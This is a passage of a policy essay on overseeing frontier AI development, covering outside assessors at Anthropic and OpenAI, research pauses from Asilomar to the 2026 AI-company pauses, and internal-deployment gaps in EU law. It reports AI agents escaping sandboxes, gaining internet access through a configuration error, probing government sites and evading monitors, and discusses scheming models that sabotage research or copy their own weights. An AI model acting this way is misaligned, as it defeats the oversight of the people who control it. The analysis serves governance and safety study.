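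| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had |
| METR team inside Anthropic, from October | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

A company's formal rights over an outside review are a poor guide to how much it removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. Anthropic had less power over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, but removed most of the key evidence. It probably removed more because the November assessment was about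 what makes its research faster, which is what its rivals would most like to know.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and so worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a better reason than most, because faster research is the danger in question. But it also suits a company with valuable secrets, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

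An assessor can still detect when a company discloses less to the public than it records internally. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

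Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather assessors investigate open questions and publish what they find. Companies could then copy one another's safeguards, which they struggle to discuss in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists with nothing to gain from faster development could join the debate. Readers could also tell a demanding assessor from a friendly one, which is very hard when both publish only a verdict.

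Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will keep some evidence unpublished. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR described its methods but left out its code and the instructions it gave to AI models. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about monitoring and accidents, because that evidence helps other developers prevent harm. It is weaker for the material behind the November assessment, for the reason McCandlish gives.

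METR's own proposal of October 2026 would be easier for companies to accept. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. None of this requires a company to reveal a training method. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says such assessments should examine whether training might hide signs of worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

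Companies also worry that assessors will leak. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from outside assessors because they may work for several rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. OpenAI had someone accompany the two visiting researchers and lent them devices that never left the building.

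The worry is reasonable, since an assessor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But every confidentiality restriction on an assessment also reduces the number of experts who can question it, as METR found while writing the Frontier Risk Report.

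### A list of things to disclose

Much of the bargaining over access and redactions happens because nobody has settled what a company should reveal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures for models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same models.

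They sort the information into four categories. The table gives one example from each.

| Category | Example | Commercial risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether an internal model is a variant of a public one | Rivals learn about a new training run well before release | Tell auditors and regulators first, and publish after a short delay |
| Usage | The kinds of task the models do | Rivals learn how the company organises its research | Publish a broad description, and give details to trusted outsiders |
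| Safety mitigations | How the company has tested its safeguards | Attackers learn of weaknesses, and the company may look careless | Publish a redacted account, and send the full documents through secure channels |
| Governance | Which employees can use the models | The company reveals poor internal controls and damages its reputation | Publish a summary, and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

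Companies unwilling to answer everything could start with four questions that Charnock and colleagues consider useful and fairly harmless:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

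The last question may be the most valuable for capabilities research. The answer includes a number that outsiders could track over time, and if it fell steeply, they would know that people could see less of how the next model was being built.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. A report tied to product launches would miss a model that the company never sells. Reports after every significant change would be more informative than quarterly ones, but the company would have to notice each change and admit that it mattered.

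Some of the remedies have drawbacks. A short delay protects a trade secret without hiding it for good, but confidential review of poor internal controls keeps the public from learning about the companies it has most reason to worry about. Charnock and colleagues reply that secrecy makes companies less defensive and reviews more frank. This is plausible for a company that wants to improve, but less so for one that only wants to avoid bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company might use a rival's weak controls to excuse its own.

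The scheme relies on companies telling the truth, and Charnock and colleagues admit that an outsider with only the report can't easily check whether they do. They think companies have little reason to lie, because a written record could be used against them later, but this deters lying only if the truth eventually comes out. They therefore point to assessments such as the Frontier Risk Report as a way to check what companies write. The two approaches work well together, because a standard list would spare an assessor from negotiating every question, and the assessor could test some of the answers.

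### Who pays and who chooses

METR does not accept payment for its assessments. According to Tom's Hardware, its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which METR also relies on for its own research. Because METR could not assess a company's models without that company's cooperation, it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

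Accenture's position is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it may not need Anthropic's money. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a finding that frontier models are unsafe would hurt that business.

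A common fund that every developer pays into, and that someone other than the developers spends, could solve the problem of payment. It would not settle who chooses the assessors, which matters at least as much. Anthropic and OpenAI currently select the people who assess them, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. A company that dislikes a harsh assessor can invite a different one next time, which could bring back the unilateralist's curse.

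METR's work at four competing companies helps prevent this, because the same people can compare what each company does. But METR is a single nonprofit, and each company invited it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiner, and the examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish an objection, but Anthropic does not have to act on it.

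### When the finding is unfavourable

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, though METR did not show that the risk was high. METR's willingness to publish a finding that Anthropic would not have wanted is evidence that the companies' control over access has not made it timid.

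A more serious disagreement followed over the early-warning threshold that Anthropic's rules set for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

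METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it was assessing, and Anthropic had continued to develop its models in the meantime. McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own view of where it stood under its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic would therefore decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold it wrote.

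Smaller findings have had quicker results. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every flaw they found that affected the safeguards it was using, although neither group had checked the repairs. A company has good reason to fix flaws in its own security, which could hurt it and are easy to fix, but much less reason to accept a finding that would slow its research while its rivals carry on.

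Embedded evaluators could at least report problems sooner. A METR employee who sees a worrying training run in its first week can warn the people in charge of it, and can later tell the public if they ignored the warning. The terms Anthropic has announced cover what METR may see and publish, but they don't give METR the power to halt a project, so that decision remains with Anthropic.

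## Voluntary pauses on a line of research

Scientists and companies sometimes pause research voluntarily. A moratorium is an agreed, usually temporary, halt to a defined kind of research. In 1974, for example, biologists put off certain experiments with DNA until they knew more about the dangers. A company can also pause on its own, for instance by delaying a training run until it has fixed its security.

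Pauses differ in who calls them, what stops, who could ignore them, what ends them and what replaces them. If a pause is vague about which work it covers, people can describe their work as something else and continue. A pause with no stated end condition may last only until someone loses patience.

### The letter of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg presented his research and about eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight. Some scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread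 cancer, and Berg put off inserting the DNA into the bacteria.

By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two other Californian researchers, had a method simple enough for many laboratories to use. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, only a small circle of scientists had discussed the risks until then, but that year the participants at a conference decided to make their concerns public. The National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to lead a committee.

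In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
- Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells.

The letter asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop. The pause would last until scientists understood the hazards better or had better ways to contain them. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

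No breaches are known, although nobody was checking for them. The pause was fairly easy to keep because a biologist could tell from the materials on the bench whether the letter covered an experiment. The signatories were also among the people best placed to do the experiments, so they were giving up their own chance to do them first. And everyone could expect a decision within months on what would follow the pause.

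Some scientists still resented precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier safety meeting, Francis Black of Yale University argued that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

### Containment matched to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume, but required stricter safeguards against organisms escaping the more dangerous an experiment might be. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms.

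The NIH turned this idea into detailed Guidelines, published in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary equipment and good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that throws many droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards, and safety cabinets for most work |
| P4 | A sealed area with airlocks, showers and closed cabinets |

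The Guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that survive poorly outside a laboratory. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a strain so weak that no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive in nature, and EK3 required further tests to confirm this. Researchers could trade physical containment for biological containment, or the reverse. To copy primate DNA, for example, they needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

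From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, as tests and experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. This flexibility is probably the best feature of the Asilomar approach. Scientists could accept strict rules more easily because they expected them to change with the evidence.

### Whom the Guidelines bound

The Guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, and other federal agencies applied them to the work they funded. A company that paid for its own research could legally ignore them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Many companies said they followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and the NIH later offered to review company plans while protecting trade secrets.

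The gap mattered because the technique soon became valuable. Boyer and an investor founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the Guidelines appeared. Genentech then raced a Harvard University team to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team used copied human DNA, so it had to work in a P4 laboratory, and in 1978 it travelled to a British military site that had one. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech and its partners built the insulin gene chemically, a method the Guidelines restricted much less, and succeeded that year. A company could therefore gain an advantage without breaking the rules by choosing a method they barely restricted.

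In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. A 1977 ordinance made the federal rules, with some additions, binding on everyone in Cambridge, including companies the federal rules did not cover.

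### Questions that Asilomar left out

The organisers of the 1975 meeting limited it mostly to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, although both worried the public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the press already widely used terms such as "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s, and that scientists often disliked their negative connotations. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it.

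*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, took effect a month after Asilomar. So governments dealt with weapons through that treaty, but no comparable body took up the ethical questions.

The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in four days. But Kennedy was right that people with careers at stake shouldn't decide alone what risks their neighbours must accept. The members of the Cambridge board studied the evidence and reached a moderate conclusion, which weakens the usual defence that ordinary people could not have handled the subject.

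### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each of their main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

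Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. They thought that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away.

Scientists followed this up with international meetings in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Discussion has since focused largely on the steps that lead towards a mirror bacterium. One step is building a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would make mirror proteins. Banning this would make a mirror bacterium much harder to create, but could also hold back drug research.

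This pause began at an earlier stage of research than the one in 1974, before anyone could do what it was meant to prevent. It has also been easier to maintain, because few people stand to earn much from a whole mirror bacterium. Agreeing on limits for mirror ribosomes will be harder, because those limits would rule out some research that people want to do.

### Disapproval without an agreement

Research can stall even if nobody calls for a pause. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines why no country has used solar geoengineering. It estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The benefit estimate depends on the judgment that geoengineering is much less risky than unchecked climate change, which many climate scientists would dispute.

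By this account, disapproval held back solar geoengineering in stages. Before 2006, scientists observed a taboo on the subject and published only one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Most climate scientists remained opposed, so funders who listened to them rarely paid for experiments. When a team proposed an outdoor trial, environmental groups campaigned against it. Without trials, governments didn't know enough about the risks to use geoengineering.

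AI Impacts concludes that preventing research can prevent use. That is plausible but hard to prove, because governments may also have held back on geoengineering for fear of conflict with other countries. The pause has also proved fragile since 2023. It depended on scientists' influence over public funders, which Stardust avoided by turning to private investors, and Britain's ARIA, a public funder, now pays for outdoor experiments.

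### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's promise

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose it if companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

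No leading developer stopped because of the letter, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. Berg and his colleagues had given up their own experiments, but most of the people who signed this letter had no large training run to give up. The letter's limit was also vague, because there was no agreed way to measure whether an unfinished system was more powerful than GPT-4.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason to reject the 2023 proposal. Models at that time could not act coherently or deceive people in significant ways, so developers would have learned little from studying them. He compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for the sake of research, but companies could still have used the time to improve security or agree on rules.

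In September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause until the safeguards caught up. This promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise that depends on having a lead offers the least protection in a tight race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

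### The pauses of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in July made companies more willing to stop some of their own work, and OpenAI and Anthropic each did so over the next five months.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
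| Anthropic, August | Outside cyberattack tests and riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and most tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause. The September pause followed another containment failure. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had probed government websites.

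Before resuming training after its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, and it resumed training on 1 October.

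The pause led to useful repairs, but OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to restart. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed, so the announcement gave outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

### Proposals to pace the whole industry

A company that pauses alone risks losing ground to others. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, made this point in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them, but they did not ask anyone to stop.

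IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and suggests a more exact version. Experts would decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and chips from that work to safety research, strengthening society's defences, or spreading the uses of existing AI. IFP at least describes what people would do during a slowdown, but it leaves the hardest part, choosing the thresholds, for later.

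Amodei's September essay, published after these pauses had begun, called for a slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal in harmful ways. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He wanted embedded evaluators, and he also wanted democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making models behave as intended.

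### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown point to the benefits people would lose. IFP, which supports preparing for a slowdown, also warns that one could delay new medicines and economic growth. How much people would lose depends on which work stops. Delaying the training of a more powerful model harms patients less if researchers can keep using existing models.

Many Americans also fear that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, for instance, and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American progress slows, they have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies would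 shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a short pause would leave most of the lead intact. A six-week pause would use up about a fifth of a lead of six or seven months, or less if Chinese developers slowed too. A pause of several years would be riskier, because it would give Chinese developers time to make advances of their own.

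TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China calls the idea a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese official could reasonably see it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, since Amodei wants cooperation on safety while the United States continues to restrict exports to China.

### Anthropic's delay since November

On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its latest AI model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

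Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company planned to use the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up restricted computing clusters and improve its training data. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop a stronger one.

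In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. He also wants regulators to be able to block training. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments and accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refuses to regulate itself could endanger everyone.

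OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also argues that developers must keep building smarter AI.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger still believes that Anthropic changed something in its schedule, because the prospectus for its share sale had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The METR employees working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm when training starts.

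The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's market value. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. His reasoning is sound if safe superintelligence is many years away. If a year or two of work would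 be enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might not need China's agreement to pause for that long.

### Why some pauses held

The cases differ most in what people stood to lose and in who paid for the research.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Money at stake | Boundary | Funder's power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Little at first | Clear | Strong | Held until rules replaced it |
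| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Very few laboratories | Little | Clear for bacteria, disputed for earlier steps | Strong | Leading researchers gave up the goal |
| Outdoor geoengineering | A few teams | Little until recently | Unwritten | Strong, except over companies | Lasted for years, now weakening |
| AI letter, 2023 | A few companies | A great deal | Vague | Weak | No general pause |
| AI companies, 2026 | One company at a time | A great deal | Set by the company | Weak | Days or weeks |

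The number of actors only partly explains whether a pause holds. In 2023, only a few companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, probably fewer than the laboratories that could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. A small group makes agreement easier, but as Joliot showed in 1939, one member with a strong reason to continue can end the agreement.

Funding probably matters most to whether a voluntary pause lasts. The biologists in 1974 risked a few months' delay, and most of them needed public grants, so a funder could turn their agreement into lasting rules. Once companies had their own money and expected a valuable product, those rules covered less and less of the field. Geoengineering seems to be shifting toward private money in the same way. Frontier AI developers relied on it from an earlier stage, and their investors profit from faster progress.

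A clear boundary helps people keep to a pause if they already want to. It would not have been enough in 2023, because a company that fully understood the letter still had strong commercial reasons to ignore it. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of clear boundaries from that of commercial incentives with any certainty, and the record may omit pauses that ended quietly.

The 2026 pauses show that a company will stop for a few weeks when its own systems are failing and it can use the time for repairs. In a longer pause, it would give up revenue while its rivals kept working. Several developers could make that easier to bear by stopping, on the same day, the same narrow kind of work, such as training models to reason in a form people can't read. They could agree beforehand on what evidence would let them resume, and have an outside party judge whether they had it.

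## Restrictions on deployment, and the gap they leave for internal use

Unlike a pause, a restriction on deployment lets the research continue and controls what people may do with the result. A carmaker, for example, can build any prototype on its own premises but can't sell a car that fails safety standards.

Restricting deployment has clear advantages for research that one actor can start alone. Nobody has to approve each experiment, so a pessimistic reviewer can't block a useful one, and officials can concentrate on a single event, the release. This approach works well when a product can't do much harm before it is released and everyone can see the release.

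### Two agreements on geoengineering

In October 2010 the countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to protect living things, agreed that climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should not take place until it had an "adequate scientific basis" and governments had properly considered the risks. They made an exception for "small scale scientific research studies" in a controlled setting. Researchers would have to show that they needed specific data and thoroughly assess the environmental effects beforehand.

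The 2010 decision isn't legally binding, and the United States never joined the convention. But Mexico's environment ministry cited the decision when it announced a ban on solar geoengineering in 2023, after Make Sunsets had released balloons there. The decision doesn't define how large a "small" study can be, or settle whether an outdoor trial can count as a controlled setting.

The decision did not prevent a large private project in Canada, which is a party to the convention. In July 2012 a company backed by a Haida village on the Pacific coast put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the ocean. Iron feeds plankton, and the company hoped more plankton would help salmon, absorb carbon dioxide and earn the company carbon credits. Satellites recorded a plankton bloom, but the public did not learn the cause until that October.

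In 2013, the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. Under the amendment, governments may not allow anyone to put material into the sea for activities listed in an annex, unless the annex says they can issue a permit. As adopted, the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, which a government can permit only if it judges the project to be "legitimate scientific research". The amendment would bind only the countries that accept it, and only after two-thirds of the parties have done so. By 2025, about half a dozen of the more than 50 parties had accepted it.

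It is hard to tell how much either agreement has achieved. No dumping on the scale of 2012 has come to light since. Scientists ran 13 iron fertilisation experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, then almost stopped, although both agreements allow research. Disappointing results and public opposition probably put funders off as well. Still, the record suggests that restricting use can discourage even permitted research, by making the whole subject look suspect.

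Both agreements rely on the large and visible difference between a trial and a full programme. Governments can let a trial go ahead and still expect to have time to object to the programme.

### What a model can do before its release

A company can benefit from using an AI model internally without ever releasing it, and outsiders see none of that use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release therefore comes too late for several of the worst risks.

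A company that withdraws a model from sale prevents its customers from misusing it, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist. The company's own staff could also use a very powerful system in secret for their own ends. AI agents might pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside machines. METR notes that this could happen during training, before the company has a finished model to test.

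METR still wants companies to test models before release, because customers can do harm too. It compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers need strong security long before anyone uses the product. In January 2025 the danger from agents inside a company was mostly hypothetical, but the Hugging Face break-in has since provided a real, though limited, example.

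In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the gap between internal and public models to matter more over time. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that automates their work first can pull further ahead of its rivals. It then has a reason to keep its best models to itself, perhaps for as long as it uses them.

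Like Kokotajlo, they worry that a few people could gain enormous power from a secret system. They also worry about "scheming" models, which secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't share. If developers automated research with a model they didn't know was scheming, it could gain access to more and more of the company's resources.

Frontier developers have so far kept releasing their strong models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access, and Stix and colleagues may have underrated this incentive to release. But a company can still gain by withholding a model temporarily, because a few months of private use can be enough to build the next one.

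The internal version may also differ from the one customers eventually get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they train to carry out any request. Employees can change a model's instructions, or let it start training runs or direct other AI systems. A test of the public version, with its filters and limited permissions, could therefore miss what the same underlying model can do inside the company.

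### How far ahead the internal models are

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best outside evidence of this gap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three recent unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. When METR published the study on 5 November, the oldest had existed for more than three months.

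Infobae reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, three months bring about as much progress as nearly six months used to, so anyone who judges Anthropic's abilities by its public models could be that far behind.

Including unreleased models also raises the estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic had put it at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models. The blogger thezvi argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The difference between the two estimates is suggestive, but 1.7 falls well inside METR's range of uncertainty. Both estimates also describe rates of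 improvement, so comparing them doesn't directly measure how much better the newest internal model is than the best public one.

Anthropic's employees describe a larger difference. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and the company doesn't become 12 times as fast just because each person feels 12 times as productive.

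The dates matter most for a rule that applies at release. If a regulator had first examined Model 2 in November, Anthropic would already have trained two more models, possibly using Model 2. The regulator could still have kept Model 2 from customers, but it could not have undone any contribution Model 2 had made to the other two.

### European law

Whether the law applies to a model before its release depends largely on a few definitions. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and are less optimistic about what the rules achieve in practice.

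The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system is "placed on the market or put into service". It also excludes systems built and used only for scientific research and development. Together, these exclusions might seem to exempt everything a developer does before it has customers.

Kwon and Casper, relying on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, read the exclusions more narrowly. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". A coding agent that a company's engineers use every day could therefore already be in service, even if the company has never sold it. The exclusion for scientific systems would cover a model trained to misbehave so that safety researchers could study it, but not one that speeds up the development of a commercial product.

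The Act's main provision on its scope mentions general-purpose models, the broad kind that frontier developers build, only when a developer places them on the market. But an explanatory passage adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting an internal model to the company's code and tools would probably meet that condition. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in court. It also concerns systems used in the EU, so an American company that used a model only in its American offices could argue that the Act doesn't apply yet.

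The Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. If a model is among those that pose the most serious risks, signatories must assess risk throughout its life, including its development. They must evaluate it again if they give it much more computing power or access to new tools, and they must report serious incidents even if they never release it.

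These duties apply during research, which makes the Code more useful here than a check at release. But the developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk and decides whether a change undermines its earlier safety argument. If it makes fifty small changes to an internal agent, it can call each one minor and never assess their combined effect.

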